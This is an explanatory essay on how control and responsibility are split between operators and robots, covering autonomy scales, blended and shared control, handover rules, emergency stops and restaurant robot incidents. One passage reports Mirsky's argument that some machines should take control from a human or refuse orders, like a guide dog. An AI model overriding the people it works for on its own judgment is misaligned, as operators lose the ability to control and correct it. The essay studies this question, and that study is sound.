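# Control and Responsibility Between Operator and Robot, from Remote-Controlled Devices to Semi-Autonomous Humanoids

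## What separates a remote-controlled device from a semi-autonomous humanoid

A remote-controlled device, such as a toy car, camera drone or bomb-disposal robot, carries out commands a person sends it from a distance. A semi-autonomous robot does some parts of a task on its own and leaves others to a person. A humanoid is a robot with a body laid out roughly like a human one. A robot's operator is the person who commands or supervises it, on the spot or from far away, and its maker is the company that designs, builds and sells it. When a toy car hits a vase, people blame whoever holds the controller. Blame is harder to assign with a semi-autonomous humanoid, partly because it controls some of its own movements and partly because it looks like someone who could be at fault.

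Those two difficulties often arrive together, and a small accident helps to pull them apart. A robot is working in a kitchen. Its forearm catches the handle of a pan, and hot water spills onto a person standing nearby. Four different machines could have done it:

- A joystick arm: one mechanical arm on a wheeled base. An operator in the next room watches a camera feed and steers every movement by hand.
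- A grasping arm: the same hardware with extra software. The operator drives it to the stove and clicks on a cup, and the software works out the reach and closes the gripper. It hit the pan on the way to the cup.
- A steered humanoid: two legs, two arms, a face and a name badge. An operator in another city wears a headset and a motion-tracking suit, and the robot's arms follow the operator's arms. Engineers call this teleoperation, the control of a robot's movements by a human at a distance in real time.
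- A self-directed humanoid: the same body again. Somebody asked it for tea, and it found the stove, planned the reach and moved, while an operator looked on with a stop button.

Autonomy and human-likeness need separate scales because the four machines rank differently on each. The steered humanoid does about as little for itself as the joystick arm, and less than the grasping arm. But it looks as human as the other humanoid, and more human than either arm.

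Researchers who catalogue robots already classify body and autonomy separately. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models, the software behind chatbots. They sorted each robot by body (humanoid, functional, animal-like and so on) and by autonomy (teleoperated, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous). Their coders agreed closely on both, scoring 0.894 for body and 0.846 for autonomy, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same body can also operate at several levels of autonomy. According to *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, experimenters have run the small humanoid NAO under hidden human control, on fixed scripts, autonomously and on mixtures of these.

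### Two kinds of human-likeness

"Looks human" can refer to semiotic or behavioural human-likeness. Semiotic human-likeness consists of the signs that make a robot seem human: body shape, face, voice, name and clothing. Behavioural human-likeness is humanlike conduct, such as gaze, gesture, conversation, apology and movement that adapts to the people nearby. The studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed include many examples of the behavioural kind, such as robots that nod while they listen, look away to mark the end of a turn in conversation, or match their facial expression to the mood of the sentence they are speaking. A shop mannequin on wheels would have the semiotic kind and almost none of the behavioural kind, while a bare metal arm that turned towards the scalded bystander and apologised would have the behavioural kind and almost none of the semiotic. Both kinds are features of the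 robot, whereas anthropomorphism is the observer's act of attributing human traits to a thing that is not human. People differ in how readily they do this.

In practice the scales affect each other for at least two reasons, one of which is mechanical. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes how a person steers a humanoid remotely. Sensors measure the operator's movements, software maps them onto a body with different proportions, and a control loop on the robot works out the position, speed or force for each joint. A two-legged robot also has to stay upright, and the operator does not control its balance joint by joint. The steered humanoid is therefore never quite a pure remote-controlled device. It could even hit the pan while catching its balance, though the operator's arm had not moved.

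The other reason is social. A robot that converses and responds to feelings needs something that perceives people and reacts to them in time, so *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* concludes that sociable robots need more autonomy. That holds only if no human supplies the reactions. Experimenters often have a hidden person control the robot, an arrangement known as Wizard of Oz. Wang and colleagues also mention an intermediate case in which software drafts the robot's replies and an experimenter approves each one before the robot speaks. Of the four machines in the kitchen, the steered humanoid may well behave the most like a human, because a person produces its behaviour.

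### What control consists of

Philosophers who write about technology treat control as something that varies in degree along several dimensions. It can be direct, as when a driver turns the steering wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger gives instructions to a chauffeur. It can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver can control a car in rain and when tired, while a poor driver can do so only on a dry road after a good night's sleep.

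Control has at least five dimensions: whether the machine follows the person's wishes or instructions, how well the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how often and how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change it or stop it altogether. The two machines at the extremes of the kitchen example differ greatly on these dimensions.

| Dimension | Operator of the joystick arm | Operator of the self-directed humanoid |
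|---|---|---|
| Alignment with wishes | High for commands: the arm goes where the stick sends it, pan or no pan | Medium: the robot pursues the tea, by a path nobody chose |
| Understanding | High: stick left, arm left | Low: the operator can seldom explain why it reached over the pan and not around it |
| Monitoring | Medium: one camera with blind spots | Medium: the movement is visible, the plan behind it mostly is not |
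| Ability to intervene | High: continuous and fine-grained | Low to medium: a new instruction or an interruption |
| Ability to change or stop | High for stopping: let go of the stick | Medium: a stop button, though only the maker can change how the robot plans |

The top row needs two qualifications. The joystick arm followed its instructions exactly and still did something its operator did not want. A machine that follows instructions closely also carries out the operator's mistakes, so high control does not guarantee a good outcome. Stopping is also less simple when the machine has legs, since a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride may fall on the person the operator is trying to protect.

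One person has nearly all the high scores for the joystick arm, while those for the self-directed humanoid are spread among several parties. The person who wanted tea set the goal, the operator watches and holds the stop button, and the maker understands the planning software as well as anyone does and can rewrite it. Each has some control, but quite possibly none had enough to prevent the spill.

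Robustness affects all five. Darvish and colleagues list delay, lost data and limited bandwidth as the usual problems of a long-distance link. With half a second of delay, the joystick operator would have the same stick and the same understanding, but far weaker control over anything near a hot pan. The humanoid that does its own planning depends less on the link, but it may be less reliable in a kitchen unlike the ones its maker tested it in.

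Replacing the joystick arm with the steered humanoid would change several rows because of the legs and the balancing software. The face and the name badge wouldn't affect the rows, but they matter in other ways, including to the argument that complete control becomes morally uncomfortable as the controlled device comes to resemble a person.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually describe the division of work between person and machine with a ladder of levels. The best-known ladder comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, and in particular of their mechanical arms and sensors. Fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist, so they looked for ways to add modest computer help while people kept the higher-level planning and decisions. Their scale, in the condensed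 form that most later writers use, has ten steps:

1. The human does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
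8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

In the example of the reach across the stove, the effect of the operator's silence depends on the step. At step five the robot proposes the reach and waits, so an operator who has looked away has in effect refused. At step six the robot announces the reach, counts down and moves, so the same operator has in effect agreed. From step seven onwards the operator learns about the spill only after it has happened, if at all. The gap between steps five and six is a clear example of a threshold of control, the condition at which the authority to determine the action, or the duty to answer for it, passes from one party to another. Whoever configures the robot for step five or step six sets that threshold, and this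 need not be the operator.

In 2014, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers developed a scale of autonomy specifically for robots. It also has ten levels, from manual work through teleoperation and several kinds of shared control to full autonomy. For each level, the scale specifies whether the human, the robot or both sense the surroundings, plan and act. This suits a physical machine better than a scale that covers only decisions. With the joystick arm, the human plans and steers the arm's movements. With the grasping arm, the human picks the goal and the robot carries out the reach. The self-directed humanoid senses, plans and acts while a human supervises. The car industry has its own six-level scale, which matters mostly for standards and law.

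Instead of assigning levels, some roboticists use a rougher measure, the time an operator can ignore the robot before its performance suffers. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, calls this neglect tolerance. The joystick arm has almost none, while the self-directed humanoid may manage for an hour. The measure is useful, but a robot may also run unattended for an hour only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

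Two of the ladders' well-known weaknesses bear directly on responsibility. The first is that a single level averages over tasks that have little in common. The survey chapter credits this point to Miller and Parasuraman, who recommended applying such scales to each subtask separately. For example, the grasping arm's driving is at step one, because the operator does all of it, while its grasping is at about step seven. The average is four, which describes a computer that suggests one option, but the arm never suggests anything. Nor would that average help an investigator determine who moved the arm into the pan.

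Sheridan and Verplank meant their table to describe one step at a time, not an average over a whole job. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the title of the original three-page table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors shortened the table, dropped the restriction and applied it to whole jobs. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Some driverless cars in a 2007 race for the American defence research agency DARPA could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the race but fully autonomous at following an empty road. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise a humanoid as fully autonomous by choosing a narrow enough task.

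Newer work tends to score autonomy function by function. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, people used eye-tracking and brain signals to direct robots in a kitchen at three settings. At the lowest, "assisted teleoperation", they steered the robot around the room, picked objects and commanded each action. The middle setting, "shared autonomy", differed only in navigation, since they picked a landmark and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest, they chose a food or drink and the robot did the rest. If a robot had knocked over a pan while grasping, the change of label from "assisted teleoperation" to "shared autonomy" would not have shown who commanded the grasp. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on hospital robots, goes further and proposes separate reports on what the robot can do, what its software recommends, how far the work can proceed without input,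 and who approves risky actions and remains accountable. The older ladders leave out that last item.

The second weakness is that a ladder makes control look like a fixed quantity, so that whatever the robot gains the human must lose. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) call this the zero-sum view, in which a human who is 90 per cent involved leaves the robot 10 per cent involved. They point out that an operator can be equally involved in controlling a plain teleoperated robot, which does nothing by itself, and a swarm of drones, each of which constantly pursues its own goal. Human and robot involvement can also both be low, as when a robot wanders at random with neither an operator nor a goal directing it.

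The ladder's division of control is a poor guide to dividing blame, though people are tempted to use it that way. If a robot did 70 per cent of the work, the operator may still bear more than 30 per cent of the responsibility, because more work for the robot does not always mean less for the operator. The drone swarm shows this, as does the steered humanoid to a lesser degree, since controlling the arms fully occupies the operator while software handles all the balancing. Sheridan and Verplank expected better computers to take over some human functions and place greater demands on others, so an operator who does less by hand may have more to watch.

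### What people mean by "autonomous"

Part of the trouble is the word. Kim and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, went through 500 research articles on human-robot interaction that mention autonomy in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", with no definition stated or implied. Of the 235 that did define it, 178 meant that no operator was involved. The rest of the definitions were scattered, and some papers used more than one. Kim and colleagues sorted them into six forms:

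- operational autonomy, the absence of a human operator while the robot is running (178 papers);
- shared autonomy, where human and robot are both purposefully involved (49);
- cognitive autonomy, how far the robot reasons, decides or makes moral judgements (34);
- non-deterministic autonomy, how far nobody has specified the behaviour in advance (18);
- physical autonomy, how freely the robot moves and how long its power lasts (4);
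- intentional autonomy, how far the robot acts towards a goal that it represents internally (3).

A real accident similar to the imaginary one shows why the distinction is useful. In early 2026, a humanoid in a yellow apron was dancing for diners at a California branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao when it moved too close to a table and knocked off plates and chopsticks. An employee said someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance mode (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot restaurant*). Three staff members held on to the robot while they tried to shut it down by remote control (ThePrint, *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California*). The company said the robot was that close to the table at a guest's request. It also told reporters that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that all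 its actions were preprogrammed (eWeek, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*).

The OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the robot's actions as "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The monitor's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. This description and the restaurant's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The robot had plenty of operational autonomy because nobody was steering it during the dance, but if the routine was preprogrammed, it had almost no non-deterministic autonomy. The second point probably matters more for deciding who is responsible, because someone wrote the dance, someone pressed the wrong mode, and someone agreed to put the robot beside a table of hot food.

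Another entry in the monitor makes a more basic mistake. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) concerns a humanoid that kicked and punched after a customer pushed it. The entry classes the machine as an AI system on the grounds that autonomous or semi-autonomous capabilities are "implied by its humanoid form and behavior". A humanoid form doesn't imply either capability, and the kicks could have been produced by a person with a handset, a fixed script or a planning program. From across the shop, all three might look identical.

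### Three senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can be a question about causal, moral or legal responsibility. Anything that helped cause the harm is causally responsible for it, which can include a robot, a badly placed pan handle or a dropped network connection. People are morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise for what happened, and on most accounts this requires some control over the event and some idea of what might follow. Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay for harm or bear punishment for it, and the law sometimes imposes it on a person or company that did nothing morally wrong.

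With the joystick arm, the three will often lead to the same person, or at least to that person and an employer. With the grasping arm, they may lead to different parties. The software chose the path that struck the pan, so it is one of the causes, but it cannot be made to pay damages. The operator may deserve some blame for clicking on a cup that stood behind boiling water, or none if the maker had promised that the arm would avoid obstacles. The injured bystander may have a claim against the maker even if its engineers took every precaution they could think of.

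## How commands are shared and when control changes hands

The human or machine that determines a robot's action at a given moment has control authority. Under shared control, the operator's commands and the robot's own commands jointly determine the action. Engineers divide the work in four main ways: the operator controls everything, software combines the two sets of commands, each side handles different parts of the job, or the robot works alone until someone takes over. One robot may use all four in a single afternoon. If a kitchen robot's arm hit a pan, an investigator would want a record of the commands to work out why.

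### Direct teleoperation

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed construction robot they built. In one mode, the operator steers every movement, wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding a controller in each hand. Software measures how far a hand has moved from its starting point, multiplies the distance by a scaling factor and moves the robot's arm to match. The arm responds only while the operator squeezes a grip button.

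Even here, the operator's control is not quite complete. The software caps the arm's speed at 15 centimetres a second, and at 8 during contact. The emergency stop takes about 120 milliseconds to act, during which an arm at full speed travels nearly 2 centimetres.

Software can also change how a robot moves while the operator still decides its path. People slow down at bends when they write or draw. Under a formula called the two-thirds power law, a bend eight times as sharp halves their speed. Ibrahim, Elhajj and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Shared Control for Humanized End-Effector Teleoperation*, applied this law to joystick commands. They recorded an operator's commands and replayed them on an industrial arm with and without the adjustment. With it, the relation between speed and curvature was on average 39.7 per cent closer to the human pattern, and the motion was about 34 per cent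 smoother.

### Blended commands

Blended control combines the two commands many times a second. The usual formula is:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_robot

Here u_human is the movement the operator asks for, u_robot is the movement the software proposes, and u is the command the robot carries out. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), the blending coefficient a runs from 0 for full human control to 1 for full robot control. Some engineers, including Chen and colleagues, use a for the human's share instead, so a value of 0.8 can mean mostly robot control in one paper and mostly human control in another.

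Suppose a pan of hot water stands directly in front of the gripper, with a mug ahead to its left and a sugar jar ahead to its right. The operator wants the mug, and pushes the stick to move the arm 10 centimetres a second forward and 10 to the left. The software has guessed that the operator wants the sugar, and proposes 10 forward and 10 to the right. Both commands include the same forward speed, so the arm goes forward at 10 whatever the value of a. Its sideways speed is another matter:

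| a | Sideways speed | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm/s left | Towards the mug |
| 0.2 | 6 cm/s left | Between the mug and the pan |
| 0.5 | 0 | Straight at the pan |
| 0.8 | 6 cm/s right | Between the pan and the sugar |
| 1 | 10 cm/s right | Towards the sugar |

At a blending weight of 0.5, the arm heads for the pan, although neither the operator nor the software directed it there. Each command was safe by itself, so an investigator who looked at only one of the two logs would find nothing wrong. An operator who saw the arm drifting would probably push harder to the left, so blending often works better than it does in this example. But if the pan is close, the arm may hit it before the correction takes effect.

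The operator seldom chooses the value of a, the robot's share of control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, noted that most systems of this type give operators no say in how the inputs are blended. In the simplest case, a designer fixes the value in advance. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, had 24 people steer a robot arm around rings of nine targets. They set the value to 0, 0.4 or 0.8 and did not tell participants which setting was active. More robot control made people faster, especially on hard targets. Their fitted equation gives about 2.2 seconds per movement for the hardest targets at 0 and about 1.5 seconds at 0.8. People also trusted the robot more at the higher settings.

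Those results come from a robot that always had the correct target, so its goal never conflicted with the operator's. The robot still needed the operator's input to reach the target, because the system blended positions. If the operator did nothing, a robot set to 0.4 would go 40 per cent of the way and stop.

Other systems recalculate a as they go. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) lists rules based on contact force, closeness to obstacles, distance to the target, the operator's training and models of trust between human and robot. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the human's share grows when the two commands diverge, when the software is uncertain or when the operator pushes hard. The software smooths these changes so that the operator can react to them.

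*Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026) derives the software's share of control, *a*, from a physical limit. It deals with robots that open the doors of furniture standing loose on the floor. If the operator commands a force of 20 newtons where the contact can carry only 15, the software's share is (20 − 15)/20, or 0.25, which reduces the force to 15 newtons. When the command is within the limit, its share is zero. The value of *a* therefore has a clear justification, though someone still has to estimate the limit.

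Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of setting a. In all three the robot has full control whenever the operator's stick is at rest, and they differ in what happens when the operator moves it:

- Takeover: a drops to 0 and the operator has full control of the arm's motion.
- Equal blending: a is 0.5.
- Agreement: a depends on the angle θ between the two commands, through a = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)). It is close to 1 when the commands point the same way, close to 0 when they are opposed, and exactly 0.5 when they are at right angles.

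The mug and sugar commands are at right angles, so the agreement rule would also send the arm into the pan. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both blending methods can cause a collision when the operator and the software steer toward different sides of an obstacle. With the agreement rule, the operator can regain nearly all the control by pushing directly against the software's direction. Here, the operator would have to steer back and to the left, away from the sugar, before going for the mug.

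Fourteen people tried the three methods in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm, on tasks that the software mostly failed by itself. On the real arm, the software succeeded in 8.3 per cent of attempts and people steering without help in 34.5 per cent. Success rose to 64.3 per cent with equal blending, 67.2 with agreement and 77.4 with takeover. In simulation, equal blending did no better than unaided steering, at 44 per cent, and did not reduce people's workload. Zhou and colleagues attribute the workload result to a task in which people had to push steadily against the software. That task may also have lowered the success rate, because under equal blending an operator who opposes a command of equal size can only cancel it.

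People did not always prefer help that improved their performance. An experienced robot user with quadriplegia ranked plain teleoperation first, although with the blended methods he succeeded just as often on the real robot arm and finished 15.5 per cent faster.

### Division by subtask

A designer can avoid much of this conflict by dividing the job into stages and giving each one mainly to the operator or the robot. In the semi-autonomous mode of the building robot, the operator chooses where to drill and brings the drill near the wall. The robot then lines the drill up at a right angle to the wall and drills the hole, and the operator withdraws the drill. The designers fixed the human and robot weights for each stage in advance. The weights change only when the robot meets a set condition, such as a small enough alignment error or stable contact with the wall, or when the operator squeezes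 the grip to override the robot.

When commands conflict, the emergency stop takes priority, followed by the limits on force and workspace, the operator's override and, last, the automatic routine. The operator can therefore interrupt the robot's drilling but cannot make it press harder than the limit allows. In automatic drilling, if the motor draws more than 5 amperes for over 2 seconds, the controller treats the drill as jammed and pulls it out. An engineer set these thresholds before any operator used the robot.

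Chen and colleagues measure the division of control with a subtask allocation ratio, which is the number of subtasks mainly under human control divided by the total. The operator mainly controls three of the five subtasks in drilling, so the ratio is 0.6. It is 0.67 for placing a bracket and 0.57 for fastening screws.

The researchers tested the robot on a mock building façade in a laboratory. Ten novices each had a briefing, 20 minutes of practice with the headset and three practice attempts per task. Each then made ten recorded attempts at each task by full teleoperation and ten in the semi-autonomous mode. The automatic mode ran 100 times per task with nobody steering. It followed pre-programmed routes and fixed rules, so it was closer to a factory robot than to a machine that plans for itself.

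| Task | Full teleoperation | Semi-autonomous | Rule-based automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53% success, 92.5 s | 82%, 38.7 s | 96%, 15.0 s |
| Placing a bracket | 4%, 198.6 s | 81%, 74.3 s | 97%, 41.2 s |
| Fastening screws | 3%, 231.4 s | 68%, 109.6 s | 93%, 58.4 s |

The times are averages over successful attempts only, and under teleoperation there were just four successes for brackets and three for screws. The same ten people made all 100 attempts in each human-operated condition. Still, the differences in success are large. Much of the difficulty in the bracket task came from swinging the arm round to the far side of a concrete plate, which the robot did by itself in the semi-autonomous mode.

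The ranking may depend on the operator's experience. The 14 people in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, whose experience with robots varied widely, scored 44 per cent by teleoperation, while an expert scored 98.8 per cent on a different and larger set of simulated tasks. Trained operators might have narrowed the gap on the building robot too.

Some of the automatic mode's lead also depended on good conditions. Chen and colleagues repeated the drilling with poor lighting, partly hidden targets and moving objects in the way. With a quarter of the view blocked, the automatic mode still did better, at 91 per cent against 81 for the semi-autonomous mode. With half blocked, the automatic mode fell to 56 per cent and the semi-autonomous mode to 77, and with three quarters blocked the figures were 33 and 73. Only the semi-autonomous mode had operators who could reinterpret the scene, correct the position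 or restart the alignment.

The laboratory tests left out problems that a real site would bring. Nobody worked at height, moved the target, tilted the façade or added controlled errors to the depth readings, and the tests with disturbances covered only drilling. The results are good evidence for giving precise alignment to software when the cameras have a clear view and the wall is in the expected position, but much weaker evidence about how to divide the work on a windy scaffold.

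The allocation ratio is of limited use for assigning responsibility because it counts subtasks without showing which ones they are. In a separate drilling experiment, Chen and colleagues moved one subtask at a time from robot to human. When the operators chose the target and made the rough approach (a ratio of 0.4), the holes were on average 3 degrees off square. When the operators also did the fine alignment, the ratio rose to 0.6 and the error to 12.2 degrees. In the main experiment the ratio was also 0.6, but the robot did the aligning and the error was 2.2 degrees. The main experiment also gave operators more freedom to recover from mistakes, so the difference in error may not be due only to who did the aligning. Even so, anyone investigating a crooked hole would learn more from the list of subtasks than from the ratio.

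### Supervision with takeover

Under supervision with takeover, the robot does the whole job and the operator steps in when needed. In *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one person supervised five robots in an outdoor rehearsal for prospecting on the Moon. In the most independent mode, the robots generated tasks, divided them among themselves and carried them out without human input. In the middle mode, the operator specified the tasks. In the least independent mode, the operator drove a robot directly, which overrode the other two modes. One robot failed completely during the mission, but the team still finished 82.3 per cent of its tasks.

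Such a system needs a rule for when control should pass. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat the human and the robot as a team that wants to keep its total cost low. Cost covers anything the designer wants to avoid, such as straying off course, using energy or burdening the operator. Four quantities settle the matter when the robot has control:

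- D, the human's cost advantage: how much lower the expected future cost would be if the human took control now.
- H, the cost of switching on the human side, including the effort of turning attention to the task.
- A, the cost of switching on the robot's side.
- p, the probability that the human intervenes.

The team can leave the robot alone, which saves nothing and costs nothing extra. The human can try to override the robot, which costs H and, with probability p, saves D. Or the human and the robot can agree to a handover, the passing of control authority from one to the other, which costs H + A and always saves D.

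An override is worth attempting when D is at least H/p. Under the published rule, the robot keeps control while D is below H/p and no greater than A/(1 − p). Above A/(1 − p), an agreed handover is better than an attempted override.

Take H = 2 and A = 10. The first limit is 2/0.8 = 2.5 for an alert operator with p = 0.8, and 2/0.2 = 10 for a distracted one with p = 0.2. The second limit is higher in both cases, at 50 and 12.5, so the first decides. Now suppose the robot is reaching towards the pan and human control would save 6 with either operator. For the alert operator, the expected saving from an override is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, well above H, so the operator should step in. For the distracted operator it is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is below H, so the robot keeps control.

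The second limit is too low when A is small. With A = 1 and p = 0.2 it is 1.25, so at an advantage of 2 the published rule requires an agreed handover, even though the paper's own table gives the handover a cost of 3 and leaving the robot alone a cost of only 2. With H = 2 and p = 0.2, the problem disappears once A reaches 8.

When the human has control, a different rule applies, and it does not depend on p. Control goes to the robot only if the human and the robot both agree and the robot's advantage is at least H + A, which is 12 in the example.

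The threshold depends on costs that an engineer has to supply. Doubling H to 4 would raise the limit from 2.5 to 5 for the alert operator, and from 10 to 12.5, where the second limit applies, for the distracted one. In both cases, the robot would keep control through worse behaviour. No instrument measures the cost of an operator's attention in the same units as the cost of spilling hot water on a bystander. Banik and Hovakimyan present the costs as something designers can tune. This is useful to designers, and it should also interest anyone who later asks why the robot was still in control.

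The operator also changes the threshold, perhaps unknowingly. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from how often the operator intervenes, giving recent moments the most weight. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% at each step without an intervention. After 13 such steps, it is about 0.2, and the threshold has risen from 2.5 to about 10. The estimate falls the same way whether the operator has dozed off or is watching closely and sees no reason to intervene. Banik and Hovakimyan recommend alerting the operator when p falls below H/(H + A). That seems wise, because otherwise the model leaves the robot in control longest when nobody is watching.

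The meaning of p also varies. In *Flip-Team*, the companion paper by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), p is the chance that an override succeeds once the human attempts it, which a slow connection or a poor interface could reduce. This meaning fits the arithmetic better, because the human loses H whether or not the override works, and an operator who never reached for the controls would not lose it. Investigators would also look at different people depending on the meaning, since a low p might come from an operator who was looking at a phone or from a maker whose override button worked one time in five.

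Support for the model is limited so far. Banik and Hovakimyan tested it on a simulated drone descending to a set height, with a simulated human whose chance of intervening they set by hand. The total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human flew throughout and 45.6 when the software did. These are reductions of about 6 and 11 per cent, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35 and 47. The worst result, 55.3, came from giving the human control whenever the error passed a fixed limit, a rule that many people would try first. That rule ignored the costs of switching and how likely the human was to respond.

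### Who may start a handover

A switching rule has little effect unless someone has the right to act on it. In what Chiou and colleagues call a human-initiative system, only the operator can change the level of autonomy. In their study, operators could drive a mobile robot with a joypad or click a destination on a map and let the robot find its own way. In earlier experiments, operators switched when performance got worse, when the situation called for it, or because they preferred one mode.

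In a mixed-initiative system, either the operator or the robot's software can change the control mode. Chiou and colleagues added software that tracked the robot's performance and could switch modes automatically. In simulation, this improved navigation and made the operator's work easier. With a real robot, the operator and the software sometimes overrode each other. For example, an operator might slow down to look round a corner, and the software might take over because progress had slowed. A log could then show control changing hands several times in the seconds before a collision.

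Requiring agreement prevents that kind of struggle, but it also lets either side block a change of control. Banik and Hovakimyan therefore require the robot to get the human's consent before taking control, but let the human try to take it back without the robot's agreement.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that some machines should have more freedom than this. At the third of Mirsky's levels of autonomy, a machine decides when to hand control back, as when a surgical robot stitching a wound calls the surgeon because of unexpected bleeding. She also describes machines that briefly take control from a human. Her model is the guide dog, which refuses an order to walk into traffic and may pull its handler away from an obstacle. The force limits on the building robot already do something similar in a crude way, since they take priority over the operator's commands.

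### When the robot decides whether to ask

A robot can also start a handover by requesting help. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained software to estimate how far a robot's next movement is likely to differ from what an expert would do. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the robot acts; otherwise, it requests help and an expert supplies the movement.

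The user sets the threshold indirectly, by naming the maximum acceptable rate of failed tasks. The engineers test the robot with many candidate thresholds on a set of tasks and count the failures with each. A candidate passes only if a robot whose true failure rate was at that maximum would be unlikely to fail so few times. Of the candidates that pass, the engineers choose the one that led to the fewest requests for help.

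The test is strict. Suppose the user accepts failure in 10 per cent of tasks, and the engineers try ten thresholds on 100 test tasks and want 95 per cent confidence in the whole procedure. A threshold then passes only if it produces at most two failures. In simulation, robots with this system had success rates 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than robots that used the same kind of software but did not ask for help.

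This changes the operator's job from noticing trouble to answering requests. If the kitchen robot's estimate for the reach over the pan is 0.3, a threshold of 0.25 makes it ask and a threshold of 0.4 makes it go ahead. In the second case the operator receives no warning, and whether the robot would ask was effectively decided weeks earlier, when someone chose the failure rate and the test tasks. The guarantee covers the average over tasks like those in the test, so it does not extend to a kitchen that differs from the test kitchens. A dropped napkin and a scalded guest each count as one failure unless the engineers define failure more carefully. A robot that is confident but wrong will not ask, so an operator who waits for requests has no protection against errors the robot cannot detect.

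The operator may not be able to answer a robot's request for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates two reasons for a robot's uncertainty. If the instruction is ambiguous, for example because there are two mugs on the counter, the robot asks the user which one to fetch. If the robot cannot perform the movement reliably, an answer from the user will not help, so the robot asks for retraining. In a commercial product, that request would probably go to the maker, who might take days to deal with it.

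Liu and colleagues assume in their method that an expert responds to every request from the robot. In a home at night, nobody may be available, and a robot holding a full kettle at arm's length cannot simply do nothing. Its maker has to decide in advance whether the robot treats silence as refusal, as at the fifth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or as approval, as at the sixth.

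## What an operator needs in order to be in control

A person who is in the room, awake and holding a stop button can still be unable to prevent an accident. Suppose the operator of the self-directed humanoid looks up from a phone just as the robot's forearm moves towards the pan. The operator can press the button in a fraction of a second, but needs longer to work out that the robot must be stopped.

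### What makes a stop button usable

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, warns that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. It also mentions a fifth requirement, authority. In the kitchen, the five would come to something like this:

- Information: the operator can see the arm, the pan and the bystander, and knows where the arm is heading.
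- Training: the operator can tell a normal reach from a bad one, and knows what the robot will do when the button goes down.
- Time: enough remains to notice, decide and act before the arm reaches the handle.
- Access: the button is within reach and its connection to the robot works.
- Authority: the operator may stop the robot without asking anyone, and does not expect a reprimand for a false alarm.

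If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless. The restaurant workers in California had physical access to the dancing humanoid, since they were holding on to it, yet they were still trying to shut it down by remote control.

Time is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose the forearm is 30 centimetres from the pan handle and moving at 15 centimetres a second, the top speed of the building robot that Chen and colleagues tested. The arm would reach the handle in two seconds, and an emergency stop as quick as that robot's takes 0.12 seconds, so the operator has 1.88 seconds to press the button. An operator who has followed the reach from the start might react in half a second. But one who has to look up, find the arm on the screen, notice the pan and judge whether the arm will miss it could need three seconds, and would press the button more than a second too late.

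For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves fast hazards such as collisions and loss of balance to automatic protection on the robot itself. People are better suited to ambiguous or ethical questions and to choosing how to recover, provided there is time for them to decide.

The stop button also has to trigger a safe response. Stopping abruptly can itself hurt someone, for example when a humanoid is in mid-stride, so the safest response could be to put the load down, back away or push less hard, depending on the task. Operators need to be trained in what the robot will do when they press the red button, beyond knowing that it means "stop".

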